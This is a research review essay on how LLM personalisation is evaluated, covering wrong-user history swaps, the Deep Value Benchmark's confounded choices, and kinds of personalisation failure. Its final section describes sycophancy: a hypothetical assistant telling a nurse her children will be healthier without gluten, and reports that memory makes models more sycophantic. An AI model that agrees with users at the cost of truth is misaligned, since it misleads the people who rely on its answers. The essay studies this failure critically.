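If a model's answers for Alice depend on what distinguishes her from other users, they should get worse when the model receives someone else's history. The *wrong-user control* tests this by replacing each user's history with another person's, keeping the task and the model the same, and measuring how far performance drops. Researchers usually read a large drop as proof that the model relies on information specific to the user. *UXBench Pro* applied the same idea to evaluators by giving them scrambled profiles.

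*Learning to Rank Explanations for Recommendation with Language Models* (Kabongo, 2026) describes a system that takes a user's past reviews and ranks possible reasons for recommending a product to that user. Giving the system another user's history lowered its score for the top five reasons on all three datasets. Kabongo concludes that user-specific histories matter.

### Changing minds on Reddit

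Zhang, Beauchamp and Wang (2025), in *PRIME*, ran a more informative version, in which the replacement users ranged from very similar to very different. Their data came from Change My View, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion, invite others to argue against it, and award a "delta" to any reply that changes their mind. The model was given a new post with a list of replies and had to pick the one that had earned a delta. The test covered 133 posts by 41 authors, whose histories contained 7,514 earlier conversations.

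Zhang and colleagues built PRIME, a system that represents each person with a written summary and a small set of extra weights trained on that person's conversations. They replaced both with another author's. To choose the replacements, they ranked the other 40 authors by how similar their posts were in meaning to the original author's, then tried the closest match and authors from further down the list, including the least similar.

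Every replacement lowered every measure of performance. Performance fell most when the replacement came from the most similar author, and partly recovered as the replacements became less similar. Zhang and colleagues suggest that two people who post about the same subjects may find different arguments persuasive, so the model confidently applies the wrong person's preferences. When the replacement is very different, the borrowed profile has little bearing on the post and the model relies on general knowledge.

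This pattern is hard to explain by topic alone, because a similar author's history would then do the least damage. But the 133 posts average only about three per author, so a few could account for the differences between adjacent grades of similarity. The swap also changed the model's weights, which makes it weak evidence about learning from a prompt.

Even when given a very different author's profile, PRIME did better than the same model without personalisation. So part of its improvement must have come from something other than the right person's history, such as its training in reasoning about these posts. The comparison also favours PRIME, because Zhang and colleagues removed 194 posts that two models could often get right without any history.

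### A stranger's history also changes the subject

Replacing Alice's history with a random stranger's usually changes the topics along with the person, and early benchmarks didn't separate the two. *LongLaMP* (2024), a set of longer writing tasks, drew its random baseline from the pooled histories of all users. Wu and colleagues came closer to separating them by retrieving on-topic items from other people's histories.

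Romanova and colleagues measured how much of the penalty remains when the replacement covers similar topics. They used LaMP's old news-categorisation task, with 15 categories and six of the journalist's other articles as the history.

Their main system converts these articles into vectors instead of pasting them into the prompt. One network turns each article into a list of numbers, and another condenses these lists, together with the new article, into eight vectors. The vectors then enter a language model, Qwen2.5-3B, ahead of the prompt and through extra connections at nine of its layers. Training changes the parts around the language model but not the model's own weights. Romanova and colleagues trained three copies from different random seeds and tested them on 1,605 articles by 323 journalists.

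| History at test time | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The journalist's own | 0.794 |
| Composite of other journalists' articles, matched on category and text | 0.784 |
| None, in a model trained without histories | 0.771 |
| A similar journalist's | 0.758 |
| Hidden, in the model trained with histories | 0.745 |
| A random journalist's | 0.692 |

An algorithm paired each journalist with a similar one, maximising the total similarity across pairs. The composite histories matched the originals even more closely. To build one, the researchers replaced each article in the original history with one in the same category by someone else, while keeping the whole set close in meaning to the original. The average composite contained work by 5.8 people.

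Always guessing the most common category would score 0.476, so the model gets most of its accuracy from the article itself.

### What each gap measures

Comparing the journalist's own history with three of the alternatives gives three very different estimates of what it is worth.

| Own history compared with | Gap in points | What the gap measures |
|---|---|---|
| A random journalist's history | 10.1 | How much this model suffers from a mismatched history |
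| A hidden history | 4.8 | How much this model depends on having the history it was trained to expect |
| A model trained without histories | 2.3 | How much accuracy a developer gains by using histories at all |

The wrong-user control measures the 10.1-point gap. Let $A$ stand for accuracy, with $A_{\text{none}}$ for the model trained without histories. The gap then splits into two parts:

$$\underbrace{A_{\text{own}} - A_{\text{random}}}_{10.1} \;=\; \underbrace{A_{\text{own}} - A_{\text{none}}}_{2.3} \;+\; \underbrace{A_{\text{none}} - A_{\text{random}}}_{7.9}$$

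The right history helped by 2.3 points, while the wrong one did 7.9 points of harm, or 78% of the total. (The parts don't add up exactly because of rounding.) The harm done by another person's history doesn't show how much the right history helps a model that may already do well without it.

Hiding the history also exaggerates its value, because the model was trained to use one. To correct for this, a *trained no-history baseline* is trained without histories. It learns to get more out of the article alone and recovers 2.6 of the 4.8 points.

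The 2.3-point gain is somewhat uncertain. When Romanova and colleagues retrained a simpler version of the system with the same seed, its accuracy changed by a full point. But the main system gained between 2.1 and 2.6 points with each of its three seeds.

The model made much of that gain without the journalist's own history. With the composite histories, which contained nothing by the journalist, it scored 1.4 points above the trained no-history baseline, about 60% of what the journalist's own history added. The real history's advantage over the composites was 0.9 points. One way of calculating the uncertainty gives a range of 0.1 to 1.8 points, and another gives −0.3 to 2.1, so there may be no advantage.

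### A large penalty without a benefit

The experiment with category labels, described earlier, shows the same problem more clearly. With only the six labels from the journalist's own history, and no article text, the model scored 0.767. With a random journalist's labels, it scored 0.680. The gap of 8.7 points is 86% of the original 10.1-point gap. By the usual reading of the wrong-user control, this means the model relies heavily on the individual. But the journalist's own labels did not improve its accuracy, which was 0.4 points below the trained no-history baseline.

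The benefit of a full history also depended on topic. Compared with hiding the history, showing it raised accuracy by 9.7 points when the new article's category appeared among the journalist's six earlier articles, but lowered accuracy by 0.7 points when the category didn't appear. A similar journalist's history beat the journalist's own by 4.6 points on the 183 articles whose category appeared only in the similar journalist's history.

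The model seems to have used the history to judge which categories were likely and combined this with the article. It wasn't simply choosing the most frequent category in the history, since that rule would be right only 43.6% of the time. Replacing two of the six articles in the history with a random journalist's lowered accuracy by only 0.2 points.

Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Personalized Modality Weighting Actually Personalized?*, found a more extreme case in recommender systems. The systems they tested learn how much weight to give a video's images, sound and text for each user. On one dataset, swapping these weights between users lowered accuracy by 4.6 points. But even without the swap, the system was 0.7 points less accurate than one that used the same weights for everybody.

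The penalty arose because the part of the system that set the weights used the same numbers that represented each user's general tastes, which entangled the two. Giving that part its own numbers almost eliminated the effect of the swap. Zheng and colleagues conclude that a swap test is necessary but not sufficient, and that a personalised system should also have to beat the best non-personal alternative.

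### Users the model has seen before

All 323 journalists in the news test also appeared in the full training data. A trained model might therefore use the history just to identify the journalist, then rely on what it learned in training about that person's usual topics. This could help a great deal, because guessing each journalist's most common category in the training data is right 67.5% of the time, without looking at the new article.

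Romanova and colleagues trained a model with the wrong histories, always pairing each journalist with articles by the same similar colleague. The model's accuracy was 0.789, almost as good as the 0.794 from training with the right histories. When the researchers then gave it the journalists' own articles, accuracy fell to 0.761. The experiment can't show whether the model was using the colleague's history only to identify the journalist or had learned something useful from the colleague's topics.

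To see how the models perform on people they weren't trained on, the researchers split the journalists into two groups, trained each model on one group, and tested it on both. The table gives the advantage, in points, of using the journalist's own history, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Own history compared with | Journalists seen in training | Unseen journalists |
|---|---|---|
| A random journalist's | 11.0 (8.0 to 14.1) | 7.9 (5.4 to 10.4) |
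| A hidden history | 3.7 (1.7 to 5.6) | 0.8 (−0.7 to 2.3) |
| A similar journalist's | 3.2 (0.9 to 5.7) | 0.65 (−1.1 to 2.2) |
| The label-matched composite | −0.1 (−1.2 to 1.0) | −0.4 (−1.5 to 0.5) |

For unseen journalists, their own history scored only 0.65 points higher than a similar person's, and the true difference could be zero. Swapping in a random person's history lowered the score by 7.9 points, which would normally be mistaken for strong evidence of personalisation.

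It could also be around two points, which would matter because the whole benefit of history in the main experiment was 2.3 points. These models had only half as many journalists to learn from, which might have made them worse at using a new person's history. Romanova and colleagues also didn't train a no-history baseline for each group. The results are a good reason to test on unseen users, but they don't prove that everything the models had learned about individuals was memorised.

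*LongLaMP* offers some indirect support. It reports results for new users and for later texts by users already in the training data. In three of its four tasks, personalising a trained model brought a larger relative gain for the users it had trained on (10.4% against 6.1% in one task). In the fourth, the gain was larger for new users. The two sets of results come from different test items, so familiarity may not be the only cause of the differences.

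### Histories pasted into the prompt

Chat assistants don't usually have a trained network that compresses each user's history, so the most relevant result for them is in an appendix of the study by Romanova and colleagues, where the researchers gave the histories to the same language model as ordinary text, with no training.

| History in the prompt | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The journalist's own | 0.662 |
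| A similar journalist's | 0.639 |
| None | 0.607 |
| A random journalist's | 0.583 |

The scores rank in the same order as before. The score with the journalist's own history is 7.9 points higher than with a random one, but this time most of the gap comes from the benefit of the right history. It added 5.5 points to the score without any history, while the random one took away 2.4.

A similar journalist's history provided 3.2 of those 5.5 points. The other 2.3 points, which depended on having the right person's history, amount to 37 articles out of 1,605. This result comes from one small model on one task, but it suggests that a prompted model can gain something from the right person's history, and that a larger share of the gain is available from anyone who writes about similar things. *Less Is Personal* found a similar pattern when histories were supplied as prompt text, since other users'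 records hurt performance less when their content matched.

The trained no-history baseline has no exact equivalent for a model that adapts only from its prompt. Leaving the history out may just make the prompt worse, so a fairer comparison would use the best prompt a developer could write without knowing the user, perhaps with clear definitions of the categories and a few examples from other people.

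*APeB*, the shopping benchmark, includes a wrong-user control on much larger models. Each shopper had looked at two products, and the models had to pick the one the shopper bought. The table gives the percentage of correct choices without a history, and the change in percentage points when the prompt included one.

| Model | Correct without a history | Change with another shopper's history | Change with own history |
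|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 68.3 | −0.6 | +11.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 70.8 | −2.7 | +12.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.1 | −0.6 | +10.4 |

A stranger's history did little harm here, so nearly all of the swap gap was a real improvement over having no history. This is better evidence than a large gap alone. However, the benchmark matched the replacement history only on length. Someone shopping for a moisturiser has probably looked at other moisturisers recently, while a random shopper may not have. A harder test would use a history from someone who buys the same kinds of product but prefers different ones. The swap was mainly meant to check whether models had memorised which products go with which searches, and a random replacement is adequate for that.

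### When the swap makes no difference

In a short experiment on film tagging, by contrast, it made little difference to the score whose history the model saw. Romanova and colleagues trained one model and tested it on 692 requests from users it hadn't seen. It scored 0.500 with the user's own history, 0.501 with a similar user's, 0.503 with a composite and 0.496 with a random user's. With the history hidden, it scored 0.451.

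This model did better with a history than without one, but whose history it was made no visible difference. Comparing only answers with and without a profile would have made the 4.9-point gain look like personalisation. There was only one training run and no baseline trained without histories, so even the general benefit of a history may be smaller than it looks.

On the other four LaMP tasks in the study, neither hiding the history nor swapping it had a clear effect.

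| Task (measure) | Own | Hidden | Random user's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citation (accuracy) | 0.671 | 0.676 | 0.670 |
| Product rating (average error, lower is better) | 0.436 | 0.447 | 0.446 |
| News headline (ROUGE-1) | 0.192 | 0.189 | 0.186 |
| Scholarly title (ROUGE-1) | 0.501 | 0.497 | 0.501 |

The differences are about as large as those between training runs. Because using a random history didn't hurt performance, there was no point in testing more similar histories.

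This result doesn't show that these tasks are independent of the user. In Salemi and colleagues' original experiments, a profile raised accuracy on the citation task by more than 20 points. Something about this system, such as its training or the way it compresses histories, may have stopped it from using them. Zheng and colleagues had a good way to check for this. They planted artificial preferences of increasing strength in their data and confirmed that their test could detect them. Without such a check, a null result could mean that the system couldn't personalise or that there was nothing to personalise on.

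### Formatting errors and noisy users

A swapped history can also lower a score by disrupting the format of the answer. When Romanova and colleagues pasted product reviews into the prompt of the untrained model, the average error in predicted star ratings was 0.75 with no history, 1.03 with the customer's own history and 1.57 with a random customer's. Adding the customer's own history made the predictions worse, but a researcher who ran only the wrong-user control would not see this and might take the gap between 1.03 and 1.57 as strong evidence of personalisation.

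The histories hurt the model's results mainly by making it worse at replying with a number from one to five. When it did, the average error stayed between 0.67 and 0.72 whichever history the prompt contained.

In the main news experiment, the researchers therefore counted an answer as valid only if the whole output exactly matched one of the categories. At least 99.6% of answers were valid with every kind of history, which rules out formatting as the cause of the swap penalty. In a separate check, a less careful method of reading the answers scored a simpler version of the system at 73.0% instead of 77.5%, but did not change the main version's score. Such an error can make one personalisation method look better than another when they differ mostly in formatting.

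Romanova and colleagues also examined whether the effect was concentrated in a few people. At first it seemed to be, since a tenth of the journalists accounted for 51% of the total effect of swapping histories. The Gini coefficient was 0.761, on a scale from 0, when everyone is affected equally, to almost 1, when one person accounts for the whole effect.

But each journalist had only about five test articles, so one or two lucky answers could make someone look strongly affected. The researchers created artificial journalists by drawing results at random from the whole pool, which removed any real differences between people. The Gini coefficient was still 0.758, so chance would produce almost all of the apparent concentration. Results varied slightly more between the real journalists than between the artificial ones, so some may benefit more than others, but five articles each are too few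 to show who.

### Can a replacement be too similar?

The more similar a replacement is to the original history, the smaller the gap will be, and an identical replacement would leave no gap. A small gap with a similar replacement therefore does not prove that a model ignores the person.

Suppose a tester replaces Alice's reading history with that of another reader who follows civilian news just as closely. A model that understood Alice perfectly might write the same summary, because both readers want to know about the town's water supply. The test would then miss Alice's interest in civilians, which is a real preference, because the two histories match on topic. A test that used a random replacement would instead count every effect of topic as personal, including effects unrelated to what the user wants.

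How serious this is depends on the task. A news article's category depends mostly on its subject, so the journalist's usual topics can help with a doubtful case, but a model has little else to learn about the person. The study by Romanova and colleagues is therefore strong evidence that a swap penalty can mislead, but much weaker evidence about whether language models can learn individual preferences.

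The composites also lack the consistent style and outlook of one person's work, because their six articles come from nearly six different people. The real history's remaining 0.9-point advantage might therefore come from its coherence rather than its owner. Romanova and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't vary topic, style, coherence and preference separately. They also note that six articles make a short history and that other language models might behave differently. Their intervals are exploratory, with no correction for the number of comparisons.

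The results from PRIME suggest a better kind of replacement. Swapping in similar authors' histories hurt performance most, possibly because those authors wrote about the same subjects but found different arguments convincing. A tester could deliberately look for such pairs. For Alice, the replacement might be a reader who follows the same reports from the shelled town but wants to know who was responsible, while Alice wants to know how people are coping. If the model's summary shifts after the swap from what Alice wants to what the other reader wants, topic alone can't explain the change. PENS could support this test because about four students wrote headlines for each article. The tester would need to find students who ticked similar headlines in the first stage but wrote different ones in the second.

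## Does a model infer why a user chose, or copy what the choices looked like?

Swapping histories shows how much a model's answers depend on whose choices are in the prompt, but not what the model learned from those choices. A user's past choices often share both a reason and a surface feature, as with the patient who chose doctors for their communication, all of whom happened to practise family medicine. The Deep Value Benchmark, the source of that example, tests which of the two a model uses to predict the next choice.

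Ashkinaze and colleagues call their design "confound-then-deconfound". In the prompt's examples, the user always chooses options that pair a value with a surface feature, such as harm avoidance with formal language. The test question then separates the two, and the model has to predict what the user will choose.

### One trial

In one published trial, user3760 is choosing between AI agents for legal work. The agents differ in their values (some concentrate on avoiding harm, others on correcting past errors) and in a surface feature, how often they send updates.

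| | Value | Updates | User's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four past choices | Avoids harm | Frequent | Chosen each time |
| | Corrects past errors | Only when necessary | Rejected each time |
| Test question, option A | Avoids harm | Only when necessary | ? |
| Test question, option B | Corrects past errors | Frequent | ? |

The prompt asks which option user3760 would more likely choose, and allows no answer except "Option A" or "Option B". Option A follows the value and option B follows the feature. If $v_1$ and $s_1$ are the value and feature in the user's past choices, and $v_2$ and $s_2$ their opposites, the *deep value generalisation rate* over $K$ questions is

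$$\text{DVGR} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\mathbf{1}\big[\text{the model picks } (v_1, s_2) \text{ on question } i\big]$$

A model that always follows the value scores 1, and one that always follows the feature scores 0.

The benchmark uses 11 values. Six come from the philosopher W. D. Ross's list of moral duties, including honesty and justice, and five from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic values, including security and tradition. GPT-4o proposed the surface features, and the researchers kept 20 after crowdworkers rated them. They then sampled 50 pairings of a value and a feature in each of eight settings, such as law and health care, for a total of 400. They tested each pairing with 5, 20 and 40 past choices in the prompt, using ten test questions for each number of choices, which makes 12,000 prompts.

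The researchers also checked that the options expressed what they were meant to. They told 20 people which value a user preferred and asked them to predict which of two options the user would choose, and 91% of the predictions were right. They told another 21 people which value and feature went together in each option and asked them to say which option was which. These people were right 98% of the time, but they could have matched the options using the feature alone, so the 91% is the better guide to how clearly the options express the values.

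In the published trial, the feature is much easier to spot than the value. All four chosen agents promise regular, consistent or frequent updates, while the value appears as preventing harm in two of them, cross-checking information in another and avoiding mistakes in the last. In the test question, the agent that is supposed to correct past errors instead resolves "potential" ones, which sounds much like avoiding mistakes, so someone could pick option B because of the value. One trial can't show how common this is, but where it happens it lowers the rate.

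### Below one half for every model

The overall rate was 0.30 across nine models and 104,725 answers. Follow-up experiments on a sample of 1,302 questions tested two changes to the prompt, asking for a short rationale before the answer and telling the model to follow the user's values.

| Model | Step-by-step reasoning | Original prompt | Told to follow values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.37 | 0.40 | 0.44 |
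| Llama 3 8B | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.36 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 0.21 | 0.35 | 0.38 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.37 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.23 | 0.27 | 0.28 |
| GPT-4o | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.29 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.19 | 0.24 | 0.30 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.23 | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.21 | 0.23 | 0.27 |
| All models | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.33 |

The rate barely changed with more past choices, from 0.31 with the fewest to 0.30 with 20 or 40. Larger models did slightly worse overall, although the smaller model had the higher rate in only three of the five pairs compared.

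All nine models date from 2024 or early 2025, and no published work appears to repeat the test on models from 2026.

### What can anyone learn from these choices?

Let $V$ be the explanation that user3760 chooses by the value, $F$ the explanation that they choose by the feature, and $D$ their past choices. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising beliefs in the light of evidence, gives the odds between the two:

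$$\frac{P(V \mid D)}{P(F \mid D)} = \frac{P(D \mid V)}{P(D \mid F)} \times \frac{P(V)}{P(F)}$$

Both explanations predict the same option in every past choice. If the user follows their rule 90% of the time, each explanation gives a run of $n$ past choices a probability of $0.9^n$. The first ratio on the right is therefore exactly 1 for any $n$, so the past choices don't change the odds. The answer to the test question depends on the model's assumptions about people before it was given user3760's choices.

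A perfect reasoner would therefore gain nothing from the extra examples, and a model that only matched wording would produce the same flat result. So the result is not evidence that the models failed to learn, or that they reasoned well.

Real users may care about both things to some degree. Arcanjo, Li and Stein (2026), in *Agentic-Priors*, use a standard model of choice in which each attribute of an option has a weight and the weights add up. Let $a$ be the user's weight on the value and $b$ their weight on the feature. The past choices depend on $a + b$, while the test question depends on $a - b$. If we start out equally unsure about the two weights, and treat them as independent and normally distributed, learning the sum tells us nothing about the difference. If we are more unsure about one of them, it does. With both weights centred on zero and variances $\sigma_a^2$ and $\sigma_b^2$,

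$$E[a - b \mid a + b = t] = t\,\frac{\sigma_a^2 - \sigma_b^2}{\sigma_a^2 + \sigma_b^2}$$

The more likely reason for a user's choices is whichever attribute people differ on more. In this benchmark, that is probably the surface feature. When Ashkinaze and colleagues selected surface features, they favoured those on which crowdworkers thought people would split evenly. They didn't ask the same about the values. Presumably most people want an agent that both avoids harm and corrects its errors, and few would consistently give up one for the other, whereas people disagree about how often they want updates. Someone who knew this would guess that user3760 likes updates.

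The differences between values fit this explanation. The rate was highest for tradition (0.51) and universalism, or concern for everyone's welfare (0.42), and lowest for honesty and self-improvement. The models were also less likely to follow a value that they rated as widely held. The odds fell by 14% for each point on a ten-point scale. This makes sense because a value that nearly everybody holds is a poor explanation of why one person chose differently from others, although Ashkinaze and colleagues find the result surprising. The analysis was exploratory, however, and a model's rating of a value's popularity is only a rough guide to how much people disagree about it.

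### Is following the feature a mistake?

The prediction is that a model will often not infer why a user chose. A rate of 0.5 would mean only that the model followed values and features equally often, and the examples give no reason to treat an even split as correct.

Ashkinaze and colleagues anticipate some of this. They describe the perfect tie between value and feature as a deliberate worst case that forces the model to put one ahead of the other, and suggest that differences between models may be more useful than the raw rates. They also say that the benchmark can be seen as a test of the leanings that models bring from training. The Bayesian argument is compatible with that reading, since it implies that the rate measures those leanings. But it counts against the stronger conclusion that models failed to infer the user's values from the choices, because the choices didn't reveal those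 values.

An assistant that acts for someone also has a practical reason to follow the value, because it has to weigh how bad each mistake would be as well as how likely it is. If the value has a 30% chance of being the real reason, following it is still better when ignoring a real value would be more than 2.3 times (0.7 divided by 0.3) as bad as ignoring a real taste for updates. That seems easily true for an agent that might harm a client's case. But the task in the prompt was to predict what the user would choose, not to decide what would be best for them.

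Copying is a much clearer mistake when background knowledge already explains the choices. Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026), in *Mimicry Without Understanding*, told GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5 about two invented currencies, Tenits and Tanas, which exchange one for one. People had preferred 28 Tenits to 26 Tanas, 12 to 11, and so on. Anyone who likes money would choose the larger amount, so these choices are almost no evidence of which currency people like. The models still came to favour Tenits when choosing between a fixed sum and a lottery. The prompt also included a statement that people tend to treat the currencies differently, which may explain part of the effect. The models were also stating their own choices rather than predicting someone else's.

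We can't say whether 0.30 is unusually low, because nobody has given people the same task as the models on the Deep Value Benchmark. The researchers told the people in the two checks the user's value, or the pairing of value and feature, so they never had to work it out from past choices. A human comparison is feasible, since *Task Ambiguity in Humans and Language Models* (2022) tested both people and models on examples that fitted two possible tasks, although the people needed some extra instructions and may have tired over 20 examples.

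A high rate wouldn't show that a model had understood the user either, because a model that assumed everyone acts on their values would score 1 without learning anything about user3760.

### Telling the model to follow the value

The explicit instruction told models to predict "based on the user's underlying values and not their shallow preferences", and to put the values first if the two conflicted. The examples alone had left open which to follow. With the instruction, a model that could tell which was the value should have scored close to 1, but the average rose only from 0.30 to 0.33. As Ashkinaze and colleagues argue, this result is a good reply to the objection that the task is ambiguous.

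The models took the same check as people, in which the prompt states which value the user prefers, and picked the matching option 95% of the time. *do llms learn our preferences or just our behaviors*, a post on the forum LessWrong, concludes that models can represent the values but don't use them in this set-up.

This is plausible, but the failure could have happened just because the instruction didn't define "underlying values" or "shallow preferences". A model could reasonably interpret a preference for frequent updates as a sign that the user values openness. The crowdworkers who told values and shallow preferences apart had first read definitions and examples of both.

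The models also had to answer immediately. Step-by-step reasoning might have helped them name the value before choosing, but Ashkinaze and colleagues tested reasoning only without the instruction. In that test, reasoning lowered the rate, and the models frequently mentioned the surface features in their rationales. Giving a current model the instruction and the definitions, and letting it reason before it answers, would be a much better test of whether it can find the value at all.

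### When a few choices should settle it

A partly confounded version would include some past choices in which the value and the feature predict different options. It would test whether a model changes its answer when the evidence warrants it, which the original version can't do.

Suppose user3760 once chose an agent that avoids harm and rarely sends updates over one that corrects errors and often sends updates. If people follow their rule 90% of the time, this choice has a probability of 0.9 under $V$ and 0.1 under $F$, so it multiplies the odds in favour of $V$ by nine. For a model that initially assigned $V$ a probability of 30%, the calculation is as follows.

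| Separating choices seen | Odds, value to feature | Probability that the value is the reason | Probability that the user picks option A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 to 7 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| 1 | 27 to 7 | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| 2 | 243 to 7 | 0.97 | 0.88 |
| 3 | 2,187 to 7 | 0.997 | 0.90 |

One choice that separates the user's value from the surface pattern should be enough to change the model's answer, and two should make the new answer fairly reliable. If users follow their rule only 80% of the time, each such choice multiplies the odds of the value by four, and two still raise its probability to 0.87.

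The confounded choices don't affect these numbers, so a prompt with 38 confounded choices and two separating ones should get the same answer as a prompt with only the two. But a model that kept a tally would count 40 choices of the harm-avoiding agent and 38 of the one with frequent updates, and would rate the two explanations almost equally good.

The test also needs a reversed version, in which the separating choices show that the user goes by updates, so the right answer is option B. Only a model that used the evidence would pass both versions, because one that always follows values would fail this version and one that always follows features would fail the other. The test wouldn't depend on which motive is deeper.

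Si, Friedman and colleagues (2023) ran a similar experiment on two versions of GPT-3 in *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*, but with ordinary classification tasks instead of users. In one case, all the examples labelled 1 were positive film reviews and all those labelled 0 were negative restaurant reviews. The model then had to label a positive restaurant review. Both versions strongly favoured sentiment over surface features such as length or punctuation. Language models therefore don't always choose the shallower pattern, and seem to choose the one their training has made familiar.

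Si and colleagues then replaced eight of the 16 examples with ones that separated the two explanations. On average, this raised the share of answers that followed the intended feature by 9 to 21 percentage points. When the intended feature was the less usual one, the later version of GPT-3 went from 30.5% to about 52%. By the calculation in the table above, eight separating examples should multiply the odds by 43 million. The models may have had trouble detecting some of the features, such as whether one sentence was longer than another, which would limit any learning. Even so, GPT-3's initial bias shifted much less than the evidence justified.

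Google Research's *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians* describes a similar problem with users. Without specific training, models often fall back on simple rules, such as that everyone wants the cheapest option, instead of inferring what a particular user wants from that user's choices. A model that does this is hardly using the past choices, so it isn't copying what they looked like either.

### Closer tests on newer models

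Several experiments from 2026 test parts of this question. Guo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Natural Personalization*, gave seven models, including GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, long conversation histories for 100 invented users. Some questions concerned preferences the user had expressed, and others concerned preferences that a reader could deduce from the reason behind them. For example, someone who buys cruelty-free, eco-friendly beauty products may also want eco-friendly cleaning supplies. The models did worse on the deduced preferences. Several did better when the prompt included a one-sentence reminder to review the user's past preferences.

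This is closer to real use than the Deep Value Benchmark, and it suggests that part of the difficulty is remembering to apply a reason, not just finding it. But a shared reason only makes the second preference likely, and a language model wrote both preferences. A model could also use general knowledge about shoppers to guess that a person likes green cleaning products. Guo and colleagues noticed another shortcut in their multiple-choice questions, where the right option sometimes stood out because the three wrong ones had something in common.

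*APM* (2026) assigns style preferences to users' attributes at random so that a model can't guess them from general knowledge. Knowing that engineers usually like short answers doesn't help, because in this test they might want long ones. The model has to learn the preference from the conversation history. Random assignment would also answer the main objection to the Deep Value Benchmark, since a model's prior leaning could no longer determine its score.

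Arcanjo and colleagues come closest to a partly confounded test on real choices. They used seven surveys in which people chose between trains, cars, credit cards or beers whose price and other attributes varied between questions. Such choices can help distinguish between explanations. For example, a person who pays more for both a faster train and a faster car is probably paying for speed.

Researchers compared two ways of using a language model to predict a person's choices. In the first, the model saw the person's past choices in its prompt and predicted the next one. In the second, the model only stated what such a person would probably want, such as how much they would pay to save an hour of travel, and a Bayesian program updated this estimate after each choice. The first method was never significantly more accurate than the second, and was up to 18 percentage points less accurate.

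Before the program had seen any choices, starting from the model's estimates made it 5 to 40 points more accurate than starting with no information. This suggests the model knew roughly what people want but was worse at adjusting to one person. The comparison can't prove this, because a model that predicts choices directly might do worse even with no past choices to learn from. The program also had the advantage of a formula designed for choices of this kind.

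Even an ideal learner needs many examples when tastes have many parts. In *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (2026), a simulated Bayesian learner decided which language model should answer each user, learning from the user's choices between pairs of responses. After 10 choices it had closed 29% of the gap to a system that already knew everyone's tastes, and after 40 it had closed 58%. A language model given informative choices should show a similar rise. In the Deep Value Benchmark, accuracy stayed flat from five examples to forty. If accuracy stays flat even when the examples distinguish between possible reasons for the user's choices, ambiguity can't explain the lack of improvement.

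## What do failures look like in the answers users receive?

A model that misreads why someone made a choice may later give them an unsuitable answer, but personalisation can go wrong in other ways. Suppose a user's profile says she is a nurse and a vegetarian, enjoyed two walking holidays, and thinks everyone would be healthier without gluten. An assistant that sees this profile could fail her in at least six ways.

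| What goes wrong | Her request | The answer | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignoring the profile | Dinner ideas | Starts with roast chicken | No adaptation |
| Mentioning it to no purpose | How long to boil an egg | "As a nurse, you'll appreciate precision: seven minutes" | Surface conditioning |
| Forcing in an irrelevant attribute | What inflation means | Explains it through hospital budgets and adds advice on nurses' pay | Surface conditioning |
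| Narrowing the options to past tastes | Holiday ideas | Lists only walking holidays | Could be either |
| Inventing traits | A birthday present | Blackout curtains, "for sleeping after your night shifts" | Surface conditioning on the word "nurse" |
| Agreeing at the cost of truth | Whether her children should give up gluten | Yes, they'll be healthier | Real discernment, misused |

*Evaluating LLM Personalization via Semantic Constraint Verification* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler scheme with two checks. An answer is correct if the right answer to the question follows from it, and it fits the user if it reflects the relevant preference from the profile.

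| | Fits the user | Doesn't fit the user |
|---|---|---|
| **Correct** | Personalisation | Generalisation |
| **Incorrect** | Sycophancy | Failure |

At least three of the nurse's six bad answers could pass as personalisation under this scheme, because the ones about the boiled egg, the hospital budgets and the walking holidays all combine accurate information with something from her profile. The scheme also uses "sycophancy" broadly. In the experiment, a simulated user's preference was just a favourite subject, so a wrong answer that focused on that subject counted as sycophantic even if the user had expressed no opinion.

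Li and colleagues had a model write four answers to each question, one for each cell, and tested whether automatic checkers could tell them apart. The results therefore show how well the checkers work, but not how often models fail in each way.

### Ignored, or mentioned to no purpose

A user may not notice that a model has ignored their profile, because a generic answer is often acceptable. Guo and colleagues found that many models don't bring up a user's preferences unprompted when they write free-form answers, the task closest to ordinary use. Even capable models did worse as conversations grew longer and users expressed their preferences less directly. The consequences can be serious. In the LUCid tests, models missed hints that the person asking about alcohol was a teenager. Ignoring a profile differs from surface conditioning because the profile has no effect on the answer.

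In other cases, the model mentions the profile without using it. *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a retired police officer who asked what GDP measures and how it differs from GNP. Claude Haiku 4.5 defined both correctly, then added that, "given your background as a retired police officer", he might like to think of GDP as similar to crime statistics, which measure a city's safety.

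The answer would be just as useful without that sentence. Given a nurse's profile, the model might have compared GDP to a patient's pulse and left the explanation unchanged.

### Forcing in what doesn't belong

An irrelevant attribute does more harm when it changes what the answer is about. In an example from Wang and colleagues, an intern with little money asked what the time value of money is, and Claude Sonnet turned the definition into advice on saving part of his income. A student who had recently become a parent asked what a balance sheet shows, and Claude Haiku 4.5 ended its explanation by mentioning her lost sleep and suggesting counselling.

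In an example from *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?*, a user asked for a gift for a cat. Irrelevant preferences in the user's profile made words such as "reunion" and "lively" more probable, and the suggestions shifted towards a party. This is a very literal case of surface conditioning, because words associated with the profile appeared in an answer where they had no use.

*OP-Bench* reports that adding memory lowered models' scores by 26.2% to 61.1% on a test for irrelevance, sycophancy and repetition. It also reports that models gave more than twice as much attention to stored memories as to the user's question. Attention here is a quantity inside the model, and a high value doesn't prove that the memories determined the answer.

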